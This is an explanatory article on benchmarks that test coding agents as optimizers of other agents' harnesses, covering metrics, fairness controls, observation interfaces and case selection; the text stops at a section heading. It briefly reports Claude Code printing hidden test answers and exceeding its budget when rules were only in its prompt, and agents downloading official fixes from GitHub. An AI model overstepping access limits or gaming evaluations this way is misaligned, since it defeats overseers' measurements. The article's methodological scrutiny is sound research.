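# Measuring whether a coding agent can improve another agent: what a benchmark must control for

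## What does it mean to test whether one agent can improve another?

An AI agent is a program that gives a language model tools, such as a search engine or a command line, and calls it repeatedly until a task is complete. How well the agent works depends partly on the model and partly on the *harness*, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. The harness determines what the model sees at each step and what happens to its output, and it can matter as much as the model. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair et al., 2026) cites a sixfold difference in performance between harnesses around the same model on a single benchmark.

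People have mostly improved harnesses by hand. An engineer reads through some failures, guesses at a cause, changes a prompt or a tool, and runs the agent again. A coding agent, which can edit files and run programs, can do all of these steps itself, and in 2026 several research groups published benchmarks that measure how well coding agents do them. Automating this work is of interest partly because manual tuning is slow, and partly because it relates to recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers its benchmark as a proxy for recursive self-improvement. The proxy is partial, because these tests change only the program around the language model and not the model itself.

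### Two agents and two tasks

The coding agent under test is the *optimizer*, and the agent it tries to improve is the *target agent*. Each consists of a language model and a harness. The target agent's model is the *target model*, and the optimizer's harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is the *coding harness*. The optimizer may change only the target agent's harness.

*VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) separates the target agent's task from the optimizer's task, which is to make the target agent better at its own. For example, if the target agent's job is to answer questions about company documents, the optimizer gets credit only when the target agent, running alone afterwards, answers more of the questions correctly, and not for knowing the answers itself.

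A *case* is one question or assignment for the target agent, and a *rollout* is one run of the target agent on one case. A language model's output is partly random, so one rollout can be right and another wrong on the same case. An *evaluation call* is a request by the optimizer to run some version of the target agent on a set of cases and return the results.

The cases are divided into three separate sets. The optimizer uses the *development split* to find out why the target agent fails and the *validation split* to choose among versions, while the *test split* supplies the final score. The optimizer sees more of some splits than others. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from the same company, Scale AI, shows it the development questions, the result on each, and a trace of the steps the target agent took. It shows the optimizer only an average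 score for the validation split and nothing for the test split.

Every optimizer begins from the same *starting harness*. Each version that it saves along the way is a *candidate*, and at the end it submits one. *Lift* is the test score of the submitted candidate minus the test score of the starting harness. Suppose, as a toy example, that the test split has four cases and each harness gets three rollouts per case:

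| Case | Starting harness, correct rollouts | Submitted candidate, correct rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| B | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| C | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| D | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Score | 4/12 ≈ 0.33 | 7/12 ≈ 0.58 |

The lift is 0.25. *Normalized gain* divides the lift by the room that was left above the starting score:

$$g = \frac{\text{final} - \text{start}}{1 - \text{start}} = \frac{0.25}{0.67} \approx 0.375$$

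A different agent that went from 0.80 to 0.875 would have the same normalized gain with a lift of only 0.075. A negative value means the optimizer made the agent worse. Dividing by the remaining room makes tasks of different difficulty easier to compare, but not equivalent, because the last tenth of a benchmark may be far harder to gain than the first. With only twelve rollouts on each side, a good part of this gain could be luck.

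### The formal problem

Write $H$ for a harness, $H_0$ for the starting harness and $\mathcal{H}$ for the set of programs that the rules permit. Running $H$ on a case $x$ produces a trajectory $\tau$, the full record of one rollout, and a scoring program $V$ gives that trajectory a number between 0 and 1. In slightly simplified notation, Ursekar and colleagues define the expected score of a harness on a set of cases $D$ as

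$$S(H; D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \text{Rollout}(H, x)}\,[\,V(\tau, x)\,]$$

There are two averages here. The outer one runs over cases and the inner one over the possible rollouts on each case. The optimizer's problem is then

$$\max_{H \in \mathcal{H}} \; \big[\, S(H; D_{\text{test}}) - S(H_0; D_{\text{test}}) \,\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j c_j \le B$$

where $c_j$ is the cost of the $j$-th evaluation call and $B$ is the budget, which may set separate limits on calls, cases, tokens, money or time. Since $H_0$ never changes, maximizing the lift and maximizing the final score come to the same thing.

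The fairness of the test depends mostly on what $\mathcal{H}$ allows. The optimizer may add, delete or rewrite almost any file in the harness, whether it contains prompts or code. It may not change the target model, the environment in which the target agent acts, or the scoring program. If the optimizer raises the score by making the harness call a stronger model, it has solved a different and easier problem.

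The optimizer also cannot measure what it has to maximize, because the test cases are hidden. Even on the visible cases, a finite number of rollouts gives only an estimate of $S$. *VeRO* (Ursekar et al.) states the goal as performance on test cases, then defines a practical objective that an optimizer can pursue, lift on the visible training cases.

Other groups define the goal in nearly the same way, and the benchmarks differ mainly in their constraints. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026), a later analysis of where the gains come from, also defines it as maximizing expected score over harnesses with the model held fixed. Lee and colleagues do too, but when the agent's running cost also matters, they report a Pareto frontier, the set of harnesses that no other harness beats on both accuracy and cost. Lu and colleagues limit the finished agent's time and model use as well as the optimizer's.

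### The loop

An optimization run is one complete attempt, from the starting harness to the submitted candidate. *VeRO*, by Ursekar and colleagues, describes a typical run. The optimizer inspects some development cases, the traces of earlier rollouts and the current code. It guesses what is going wrong and edits the harness. The benchmark software automatically saves the edit as a commit in Git, a system that stores every version of a codebase. The optimizer then uses an evaluation call to run the new candidate, and can revert to the previous version if the score has dropped. It submits when the budget runs out or it decides to stop. The test split is used only after submission. Scale Labs, the company's research arm, explains that VeRO scores it just twice, once for the starting harness and once for the best commit.

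The optimizer need not follow this order. In HarnessOpt-Bench, it can at any time save a new candidate or evaluate any saved candidate on whichever permitted cases it chooses. Meta-Harness gives the optimizer less control, because an outer program runs the loop. In each iteration, the coding agent proposes a few harnesses, and the program evaluates every one that passes a basic interface check. A typical run evaluates roughly 60 harnesses over 20 iterations. When an outer program controls the loop, the score mostly reflects how good the proposed edits are, whereas an optimizer that controls the loop is also being tested on how it decides what to evaluate.

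Lee and colleagues tested how much the inspection step matters by varying what the coding agent could read on a text classification task. Median accuracy was 34.6% with only past code and scores, 34.9% with written summaries of what had happened added, and 50.0% with access to the raw execution traces. By contrast, Ursekar and colleagues found in HarnessOpt-Bench that optimizers that spent more of their actions reading evaluation output tended to gain less on all four tasks, and that only 7 of 180 runs requested full traces. However, the link between reading more and gaining less is a correlation across different models and coding harnesses, and those optimizers already had a summary of the result on each case. Lee's experiment varied the information directly, so it is better evidence that traces can help, at least on that one task.

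### One run, step by step

A run from HarnessOpt-Bench shows what the edits look like. The target task is OfficeQA, a set of questions about enterprise documents, with 49 development, 98 validation and 99 test cases. The target model is deepseek-v4-flash. The starting harness is a deliberately plain agent of about 130 lines of Python, with three tools, a generic prompt and a loop of at most 24 turns. It scores 0.341 on the test split. The optimizer is claude-opus-5 running in mini-swe-agent, a small general-purpose coding harness.

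The optimizer saved seven candidates after the starting harness. Going by its commit messages, the first made the target agent research each question three times in parallel and merge the answers, with a prompt that described the document collection. The second fixed faults in how the harness read the target model's output: it recovered tool calls that the model had written into its text, and it discouraged premature answers. The third added a cheat sheet for a type of table in the documents and went up to five parallel attempts. The fourth rebuilt the way the agent finishes, with warnings as the end approaches, a forced final answer and a limit of 30 turns, and went back to three attempts. The last three candidates changed one number. They ran four, then five, then six attempts in parallel. (The commit messages call these attempts "rollouts", but all of them take place inside a single rollout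 of the target agent as defined above.)

The optimizer tested the starting harness and its first candidate on some of the development cases, then tried more candidates on development cases and ran the most promising ones on validation. It submitted the candidate with the best validation score. Over three runs, this pairing of model and coding harness averaged a normalized gain of 0.67 on OfficeQA, or a test score of about 0.78.

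This run involved two kinds of work. Recovering lost tool calls is a repair that required someone to notice the fault first. Going from four attempts to six requires no understanding of the documents or the failures, and it should raise the cost of every answer by about half. A good engineer might reasonably try it anyway, as an experiment to find the point where more attempts stop being worth the cost. The formal problem doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of work, because it rewards anything that raises the test score within the rules. Readers can't tell from the final 0.67 alone how much of it came from diagnosis. They can't work it out from the commits either, since most of the early ones bundle several changes together.

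There is a clearer case of diagnosis in another claude-opus-5 run, this time with Claude Code on the research benchmark BrowseComp-Plus. One test question asked for the title of a television episode from the 1980s. The search tool in the starting harness showed only the first 512 words of each document, and the title appeared much further down, in a fan blog that began with a different production. The search returned this blog at least 25 times in each of three rounds, but the target agent never opened it, ran out of turns, and guessed. In its first commit, the optimizer changed the search tool so that every result also displayed the passage that best matched the query. After that, the title passage appeared in the first search of all three attempts, and all three answered correctly. The commit also added a new prompt, searches with several queries at once, and a safeguard against deadlines.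 Ursekar and colleagues did not test these changes separately, but judging from the traces, the search change probably caused the improvement.

### What differs from an ordinary coding benchmark

SWE-bench, a well-known test of coding agents, gives the agent a real bug report from a software project. The agent writes a patch, and the project's tests show whether it works. Those tests usually take little compute and give the same verdict each time. Testing an optimizer's changes to another agent takes more compute, and the results can vary from run to run.

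Scoring one candidate takes a lot of compute because it means running a whole agent on many cases. In the OfficeQA setting above, the submitted candidates used an average of 1.8 million target-model tokens per test rollout, nearly all of them input. At that rate, a single pass over the 98 validation cases would take around 176 million tokens. Scores also vary somewhat between runs of the same candidate, so the optimizer has to decide whether to keep or revert an edit without being sure that it helped. Ursekar and colleagues argue that the compute needed for evaluation changes the nature of the task. When each evaluation takes a lot of compute, an optimizer has to choose each change based on what earlier rollouts revealed, rather than trying a great many candidates and keeping whichever scores best without understanding any of them.

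There is also no correct harness for a grader to compare against, and the optimizer never reaches a point where all the tests pass and the work is done. Very different approaches can produce a working agent. HarnessOpt-Bench's starting harness for GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions for general assistants, is a stub that answers nothing. In one run, claude-opus-5 built a working agent from the stub and then made a few large redesigns, including parallel research with voting and a way to handle video. In another, gpt-5.6-sol made many small changes to search and file handling and screened most of them on development cases before validating. The only way to compare the resulting agents is to run both on cases that neither optimizer has seen.

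### Where the benchmarks came from

The idea of automating this work predates the benchmarks. DSPy, a framework that Omar Khattab and colleagues introduced in 2023, tunes the prompts and worked examples in a language-model program and leaves the rest unchanged. In the same year, Eric Zelikman and colleagues published STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer, in which a language model rewrites the program that directs its attempts to improve code. ADAS, by Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, later had one agent write entire new agents as code, drawing on its earlier discoveries. Each of these allowed more of the system to change, but people still designed the procedure that governed the search.

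*Auto-Enhance*, presented by Brown, Labib and colleagues at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop, was an early attempt to benchmark this ability. A "top-level" agent tried to raise the scores of "reference agents" on tasks from existing benchmarks. The attempt may have been too early, since Lee and colleagues think that handing diagnosis and editing to a coding agent became practical only around early 2026, after coding agents had improved a great deal. VeRO and Meta-Harness both appeared at about that time. They were developed independently but have similar designs, with a stored history of candidates and a limit on evaluation.

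Later benchmarks call the optimizer a proposer, meta-agent, evolver or builder, and give it somewhat different jobs. VeRO (Versioning, Rewards, and Observations) is both software for running such tests and a benchmark of five tasks, from mathematics to customer-service tool use. HarnessOpt-Bench builds on that software and compares five frontier models as optimizers on four tasks, with 180 runs in its main experiment. In *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the optimizer has to improve one harness shared by search, office and general tasks, with 160 validation cases and 448 test cases. The best result, from GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 29.7 to 46.3 points out of 100, a lift of 16.6 points and a normalized gain of about 0.24. *AIE-Bench* (Mishra, Palanimalai and colleagues, 2026) covers terminal work and tool calling, and includes the case in which an agent improves itself.

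Two more benchmarks test whether an agent can build another agent. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, the optimizer receives an interface specification, some development cases and 12 or 24 hours to write an agent for one of five domains, including mathematics, competitive programming and software repair. It has no working agent to start from, so Lu and colleagues compare the results with human-built agents instead of reporting lift. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) has 25 tasks: ten ask the optimizer to build a new agent from a written requirement, ten to add features to an existing agent, and five to raise a working agent's score. Only the last five match the formal problem above, and they are scored by the share of the remaining gap that the optimizer closes, which is the same as normalized gain.

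*$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026) has a coding agent work out the specification for a customer-service agent from scattered evidence and then build that agent. There is no official evaluation, so the coding agent must write its own tests. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) spans six layers of AI development. Building at this scale takes many of the skills needed to improve an agent, but these benchmarks do not isolate what an optimizer adds to an agent that already works.

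## What has to be the same for every optimizer?

One optimizer may achieve a larger lift than another because it is more skilled, but also because it had more evaluations, more detailed feedback or a stronger target model, or because its target agent ran on a day when a web search service worked better. A fair comparison has to hold these other factors equal.

### VeRO's six requirements

Ursekar and colleagues set out six requirements for software that compares optimizers, and built VeRO to meet them.

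| Requirement | What the software does | Advantage it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Versioning | Saves every change to the target agent as a snapshot | Being able to return to a good earlier candidate when a rival has overwritten its own |
| Budget enforcement | Counts evaluation calls and refuses any beyond the limit | More attempts |
| Permission control | Blocks access to test data, changes of target model and edits outside the permitted files | Seeing the answers, using a stronger model or altering the scoring |
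| Reproducible execution | Runs each candidate with fixed software versions in an isolated environment | A better score from a changed environment |
| Structured traces | Records inputs, outputs, intermediate steps and scores | A clearer record of what went wrong |
| Standard observation interface | Gives every optimizer the same access to past candidates and results | Private information |

Putting the rules in an optimizer's prompt doesn't ensure that it follows them. When Ursekar and colleagues relied on the prompt alone, Claude Code printed test questions with their answers and exceeded its budget.

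Coding agents also come with their own tools for editing files and running commands, which makes it harder to treat them equally. VeRO handles this with hooks, small programs that run automatically whenever an agent uses a tool. A hook commits each change, whichever editor the agent uses, and every evaluation goes through the same check.

### What the optimizer sees

The observation interface needs the most explanation. Write $O$ for the optimizer, $H_i$ for the $i$-th candidate and $R_i$ for the records of its evaluations. In slightly adapted notation, each step of the search is

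$$H_{t+1} = O\big(\,f(\{H_i, R_i\}_{i=0}^{t}),\; C\,\big)$$

The function $f$ is the observation interface. It determines which earlier candidates the optimizer can see, whether it sees full traces or only summaries, and individual cases or only averages, and which tools it must use to access this information. $C$ is everything else the optimizer receives, such as a task description and advice on how to proceed. If $f$ or $C$ differs between two optimizers, a difference in their scores may not be due to $O$ at all.

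Lee and colleagues found a large effect when they added raw traces to what a coding agent could read. The form of the information might matter too, even when its content is the same. In a small test on 89 terminal tasks, Ursekar and colleagues gave Claude Code the traces and task data either through query tools or as plain files, with the same budget. The target agent's score rose from 30.3% to 37.1% with query tools and stayed at 30.3% with files. They ran each condition only once, so they rightly do not attribute the difference to the interface.

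HarnessOpt-Bench fixes the interface for every optimizer and leaves the coding harness open.

### Pinning the target agent's side

The optimizer may not change the target model, the environment or the verifier (the scoring program), and all three must also be the same for every optimizer. Ursekar and colleagues define each task in HarnessOpt-Bench to include them, so changing any of them creates a different task, not a better candidate. A more lenient verifier would raise scores without improving the harness, and an environment with longer time limits would favor slow agents.

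In HarnessOpt-Bench, every model call goes through a gateway that accepts only approved models. Fixing a model's name may not be enough, because several companies may serve the same open model, some in a compressed form that behaves slightly differently. In *Harness or Model?*, a comparison of coding harnesses, Arjmandi (2026) therefore tied one model to a single provider and checked before each phase which model was answering. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) left these choices at their defaults, and they warn that the provider's settings and routing can shift between runs.

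The software around the model can also change. A harness depends on dozens of published code packages, and a new release of any of them can break it or change its behavior. VeRO and HarnessOpt-Bench use a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package, so that a candidate from March runs with the same code in June. *HarnessFlow* (2026), which compares methods for searching over harnesses, goes further and uses one frozen copy of the execution software for the search, the baselines and the final evaluation. Without such measures, a benchmark's tasks can break over time. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) uses a repaired edition of a terminal benchmark in which 28 of the 89 tasks needed corrections, some because outside dependencies had changed.

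HarnessOpt-Bench also runs each rollout in a new sandbox, an isolated computer environment that it discards afterwards, so files, installed packages or stuck processes from one rollout can't help or harm the next.

Small technical differences can outweigh the effects a benchmark is meant to measure. HarnessOpt-Bench ran two versions of the open-source agent OpenCode on its terminal tasks. The standard release scored 0.607 and timed out on 9 of 111 trials. A version built from source, which reached the same target model through a more generic connection, ran more slowly. It timed out on 45 trials and scored 0.380. That gap of 0.227 is larger than the average gain of any optimizer on those tasks when starting from the benchmark's usual harness.

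Pinning removes differences that could systematically favor one optimizer. Repeated runs have to deal with the randomness that remains.

### Live web services

An agent that searches the live web depends on pages and services that a lockfile can't pin. Pages change or disappear, search engines reorder their results, and services go down. Some target agents in VeRO use Wikipedia and web search, and Ursekar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that succeeds today may therefore fail tomorrow, even if its code has not changed.

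If a benchmark tests one optimizer in the first week and another in the second, and the search service degrades in between, every run of the second optimizer suffers. Averaging over more runs would reduce ordinary noise, but it doesn't remove this bias. Alternating between the optimizers would spread the effect more evenly, but their scores would still not be comparable with those of an optimizer tested a year later.

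The usual remedy is to replace the web with a fixed collection of documents. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) does this for BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult research questions, using a corpus that human annotators have checked. A fixed collection also separates the agent's skill from the quality of its search engine. *UniACE* (2026) moved BrowseComp to a local environment for similar reasons, and had to find new sources for questions whose original pages had expired. HarnessOpt-Bench uses BrowseComp-Plus for one of its four tasks, though on GAIA at least some of its agents still search the web.

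A frozen corpus is less realistic than live web access, because coping with broken pages and changing results is part of a research agent's job. That seems acceptable for comparing optimizers. Live access can also expose the answers. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, discarded their early coding runs with web access after agents downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of the trials on two model families.

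### The optimizer's own tools

Deciding what should be equal on the optimizer's side is harder, because the coding harness is part of the optimizer. VeRO's main experiment shows the difficulty. It compared several setups on five tasks, running each setup three times per task. The rows below all used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the optimizer's model and the same prompt.

| Setup | What the optimizer had | Average score |
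|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | – | 0.50 |
| Claude Code, plain | Its own tools; it had to run the target agent from the command line and interpret the output | 0.53 |
| Claude Code with VeRO tools | Also evaluation tools, viewers for traces and data, a library of agent design patterns and automatic commits | 0.55 |
| VeRO's own agent, default | Similar VeRO tools and the same library in a different coding agent, with sub-agents | 0.61 |
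| VeRO's own agent, orchestrator | Had to delegate all reading and editing of code to sub-agents | 0.57 |
| VeRO's own agent, resources only | Could edit only prompts, tool descriptions and parameters | 0.54 |

Ursekar and colleagues claim too much when they conclude from the rise from 0.53 to 0.61 that VeRO is necessary for this kind of work. The cleanest comparison is between the two Claude Code setups, which use the same agent and model, and there the average score rose by only 0.02. The average score rose by 0.06 on a science benchmark and fell by 0.04 on customer service, and the average of the best runs was 0.59 in both setups. Even this comparison adds the tools and the pattern library at the same time, so it can't separate their effects.

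The other 0.06 appeared when VeRO's own agent replaced Claude Code. Both setups had VeRO's evaluation tools and the library, so those cannot explain the difference by themselves. It could come from the new agent's control loop, its built-in prompts, its use of sub-agents, or an interaction between the tools and an agent designed around them. *AGL-SKILL* (Tsui, Zhang and Yang, 2026), a later study of coding agents as optimizers, also attributes the larger gain to the different agent. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to run each coding agent with and without the tools, and with and without the library.

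In the same table, changing the configuration of VeRO's own agent with the model fixed moved the average from 0.54 to 0.61. With the orchestrator configuration fixed, changing the model moved it from 0.52 for GPT-5.2-Codex to 0.59 for Claude Opus 4.5. The agent's configuration, which a leaderboard might mention only in a footnote, mattered as much in this experiment as the choice among three frontier models.

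### Native and shared coding harnesses

HarnessOpt-Bench (Ursekar et al.) found no consistent advantage to running a model in its native coding harness, the one its developer built around its own models. It ran each of five models on four tasks in the model's native harness (Claude Code, Codex or Kimi CLI) and in two shared ones, opencode and mini-swe-agent. In 20 comparisons with opencode, the native harness won 10 and lost 10. In 20 with mini-swe-agent, it won 6, lost 13 and tied once.

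The second result is only weak evidence of a disadvantage. If every comparison were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 6 would come up about one time in six. The comparisons also aren't independent. Five of the 13 losses come from BrowseComp-Plus, where mini-swe-agent beat the native harness for every model. On GAIA, the native harnesses were ahead for most models. For example, gpt-5.6-sol had a normalized gain of 0.11 in Codex and 0.38 in mini-swe-agent on BrowseComp-Plus, but 0.45 in Codex and 0.37 in mini-swe-agent on GAIA.

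Studies of ordinary coding tasks support the same conclusion, although they are only indirect evidence about optimizers. Arjmandi ran the same 80 tasks in a vendor's native harness and a neutral one. In the native harness, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 percentage points lower and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Vats and Golev found differences of 0 to 8 points among three harnesses, but up to a fortyfold difference in tokens per solved task.

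Liu and Han reran the same model in the same harness, a control that most such studies lack. On 45 hard tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. But a few pairings of model and harness showed real effects. With one Qwen model, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, apparently because it didn't continue responses that had reached the output limit. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode led mini-swe-agent by 14 points. Using the same harness for every model can therefore still favor some models over others.

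Two studies of longer tasks are closer to what an optimizer does. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents hours to improve models, algorithms and software. Changing the harness moved a model's best score out of three runs by at most 0.035 on a 0-to-1 scale and did not change the ranking of the three models tested. The average of the three runs moved more, by up to 0.055, which suggests that the harness mostly affected reliability.

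*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when agents had to train small language models. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% in Codex but 7.7% in OpenCode, hardly above the 7.5% of the untrained models. Claude Opus 4.5 did equally well in Claude Code and OpenCode. The OpenCode results come from single runs, but the standard deviation between the Codex runs was only 2.5 points, so the 12-point gap is unlikely to be luck. Together, these studies suggest that the coding harness makes little difference on average but a large one for certain pairings of model and harness, which are hard to predict.

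### The instructions

Instructions are part of $C$ in the formula above. A benchmark can easily give every optimizer the same instructions, but identical instructions aren't necessarily neutral. Ursekar and colleagues compared four sets of instructions for improving two versions of a GAIA agent, a simple one with 4 tools and a sophisticated one with 6 tools and a much longer prompt. They ran each combination four times. The table shows percent accuracy on FACTS, a set of 890 factual questions, with the standard deviation between runs.

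| Instructions | Lines | Main content | Simple agent | Sophisticated agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | – | – | 54.7 | 64.7 |
| Cookbook+Reasoning | 398 | Pattern library and a four-phase workflow | 57.9 ± 6.8 | 66.6 ± 2.1 |
| Minimal | 140 | Basic instructions, no library | 53.7 ± 5.2 | 68.7 ± 1.5 |
| Tool-Centric | 396 | Library and detailed advice on tools | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 68.0 ± 1.6 |
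| Evidence-Based | 503 | One change at a time, and a list of practices to avoid | 53.3 ± 1.1 | 66.6 ± 0.9 |

The instructions that helped the simple agent most tied for last on the sophisticated one. The short version did best on the sophisticated agent but left the simple one slightly worse than it had started. For the simple agent, the instructions affected the spread even more than the mean. With Cookbook+Reasoning, the best run gained 10.5 points and the worst lost 5.4, so a researcher who ran it only once could have reported either a success or a failure.

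Ursekar and colleagues see a tradeoff in which freer instructions give less consistent results but higher peaks. That fits the simple agent's results but not the sophisticated agent's FACTS scores, where the instructions with the largest spread had neither the best mean nor the best single run. The optimizers had worked on GAIA questions, so FACTS measures how well their changes carried over to a related task. On the 87 held-out GAIA questions, the sophisticated agent's four averages ranged from 45.4% to 47.1%, a difference of about one and a half questions.

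Newer models may need less guidance. Tsui and colleagues gave claude-opus-5 and gpt-5.6-sol either a bare task prompt or the prompt plus guidance written for optimizing agents. The guided runs scored lower more often than higher and mostly reached the same solutions as the unguided runs. Each condition had at most three runs, so guidance could still have a small benefit, but the results suggest that a short common prompt is a reasonable default.

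### What a ranking ranks

Ursekar and colleagues exclude native harnesses, such as Claude Code, from HarnessOpt-Bench's ranking of models, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a model's rank was due to the model or its harness. They rank the five models within each shared harness, opencode and mini-swe-agent, and average the results. Claude-opus-5 comes first and gpt-5.6-terra last in both harnesses, but claude-sonnet-5 is second under opencode and fourth under mini-swe-agent.

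The model does seem to determine first place. On three of the four tasks, claude-opus-5 had a higher average gain in its worst coding harness than any other model had in its best, although the margin was only 0.01 on two of those three. The middle places depend on the combination of model and harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that among models of similar ability, the harness often matters more than the model. The middle places in HarnessOpt-Bench are consistent with that, but the first and last places are not.

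The right comparison depends on the question. A company choosing a tool should compare complete packages of model, harness and instructions, because that is what it will use. Someone who wants to know whether models are getting better at improving agents should give every model the same harness and instructions, and preferably repeat the comparison in other harnesses, since any single one may suit some models better than others. HarnessOpt-Bench comes close to this, but its main experiment varied only the models, coding harnesses and tasks, so its ranking could still depend on the instructions.

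In either case, a product name does not identify what was tested. Liu and Han's runs of "Claude Code" alone span releases 2.1.259 to 2.1.280. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, asks leaderboards to require the exact harness version and a fingerprint of the environment with every submission. For optimizers, the instructions should be published too.

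## Which tasks and starting agents leave room to show skill?

An optimizer can show skill only where the target agent's score depends on its harness, meaning the prompts and tools around the model. If the model always gets a question right, or always gets it wrong, whatever the harness, good and poor optimizers will score the same on that question. A benchmark made of such questions could be fair but couldn't show which optimizer is better. The starting harness also matters, because an agent that already works well leaves less to improve.

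### Tasks that respond to the harness

The five tasks in VeRO differ a lot in how much room they leave to show skill. The table shows the target agent's starting score on each task and the lowest and highest averages that Ursekar and colleagues obtained from eight optimizer setups. The target model was always GPT-4.1 mini.

| Task | Content | Start | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
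| GAIA | Multi-step questions | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| TAU-Bench Retail | Customer service with tools | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The first three tasks reward good use of tools, and the setups ended up 0.14 to 0.19 apart on them. They ended up only 0.02 apart on MATH and 0.07 apart on GPQA. The GPQA gap is hard to distinguish from noise with only 100 test questions.

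The starting agent already scored 0.87 on MATH, so it had little room to improve. GPQA is more puzzling, because the starting score left as much room there as on SimpleQA. Ursekar and colleagues conclude that the target model itself limits performance on both reasoning tasks, since a larger evaluation budget didn't help either. Their choice of questions may also have contributed. They kept only the SimpleQA questions that three stronger models had failed to answer directly, which probably favored tasks where a better search tool would help.

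*Elicitation or Expansion?* offers a plausible explanation for the contrast. When an agent uses tools, its harness affects what it does and therefore what information it sees, but when the agent only answers a fixed question, the harness can do little more than present the same input differently. One question in HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several articles, was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The starting harness used its second search to repeat the question and never found the producer's article in 128 rollouts. The optimized harness searched for the name it had just found, reached the article in 125 of 128 rollouts, and answered correctly in 122.

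Scores on fixed-input tasks can also improve, though. In the same study, an optimized harness raised accuracy on LawBench, a legal classification task, by 25 percentage points. About 21 of those points came from cases that the target model had solved at least once in 64 attempts with the starting harness. On USPTO, a chemistry task, the target model failed all 64 attempts on 68 of 100 cases, even after optimization. Most of the room for improvement seems to be in cases that the target model can solve sometimes but not reliably.

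Sensitivity also depends on which harnesses are being compared. Liu and Han ran four models on 445 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found an average difference of 0.2 points between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, with a 90% interval from -0.9 to 1.2. They also cite a coding study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Coding tasks may therefore clearly distinguish a poorly connected harness from a working one even when they barely distinguish two mature harnesses.

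### How Evo-Bench selects its cases

Huang and colleagues selected the cases in Evo-Bench by three criteria: scores should respond to the quality of the harness, scores on the validation and test splits should respond similarly, and the search should be long enough for repeated diagnosis and revision.

Checking the first criterion takes a varied set of harnesses. Huang and colleagues had four frontier models improve the same minimal agent on 320 separate tasks, which produced 73 evaluated harnesses. They picked 12 of these, three from each model's run, to cover a range of designs. They then ran all 12 on 2,329 candidate cases from five existing benchmarks and computed each case's sensitivity:

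$$\text{Sens}(x) = \text{corr}_h\big(\,m_h(x),\; Q_h^{(-x)}\,\big)$$

Here $m_h(x)$ is the score of harness $h$ on case $x$, and $Q_h^{(-x)}$ is its average score on all the other cases. The correlation is computed across the 12 harnesses. A high value means that harnesses that do well on the other cases also tend to do well on this one.

Keeping the cases on which scores vary most would be simpler, but variation can be unrelated to quality. Suppose three harnesses average 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. A case that only the best harness solves has a sensitivity of 0.87 and a case that only the worst one solves has -0.87, but both have the same variance.

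Huang and colleagues removed the 397 cases with zero or negative sensitivity and grouped the rest by difficulty. They then randomly divided the most sensitive cases in each group between validation and test. The two splits therefore have similar difficulty, and a plot of the selected cases shows that they also cover similar ranges of sensitivity. This is reasonable but indirect evidence for the second criterion. It would be more direct to check whether the harnesses that gain most on validation also gain most on test.

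For the third criterion, they allowed up to 20 evaluations, 1,000 steps and 48 hours. They also ran two models with half and three quarters of this allowance, and both did better with each increase. They ran every experiment only once, so some of this improvement could be luck.

The sensitivity estimates for single cases are rough. With only 12 harnesses, a case unrelated to quality would typically show a correlation of about 0.3, positive or negative, and the average sensitivities in Evo-Bench are between 0.26 and 0.39. The share of rejected cases is more informative, because about half of all unrelated cases should come out at zero or below. That share was 6% and 8% for the two search benchmarks, BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of expert-level academic questions), 32% and 44% for the two office benchmarks, and 38% for the general one. The general benchmark had so few cases left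 that Huang and colleagues kept eight with slightly negative values to fill their quotas.

The final results were similar. Nine optimizers gained between 12.5 and 34.8 points on search, but their office work scores changed by only -0.6 to 3.3 points, so the overall ranking mostly reflects gains on search. About 13 of the 16.6 points that GPT-5.6 Sol gained overall came from search. The starting harness had only a shell tool and a way to submit an answer, so adding web tools probably explains much of that gain.

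The target model also affects how much room a task leaves for improvement. Office scores hardly moved from 38.4 with the usual target model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With a weaker one, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they rose from 14.2 to 33.0 under one optimizer and to 34.0 under another. Changing the harness can therefore raise office scores, but perhaps only when the target model needs more help.

Evo-Bench selected its cases using harnesses from four models, three of which also competed in it and took the first three places. They may be the best optimizers, but the selection could also have given them an advantage, because it favors cases that respond to the kinds of improvements these models make. Repeating the selection with harnesses from other models, or from human engineers, would help separate these explanations.

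### Starting in the middle of the scale

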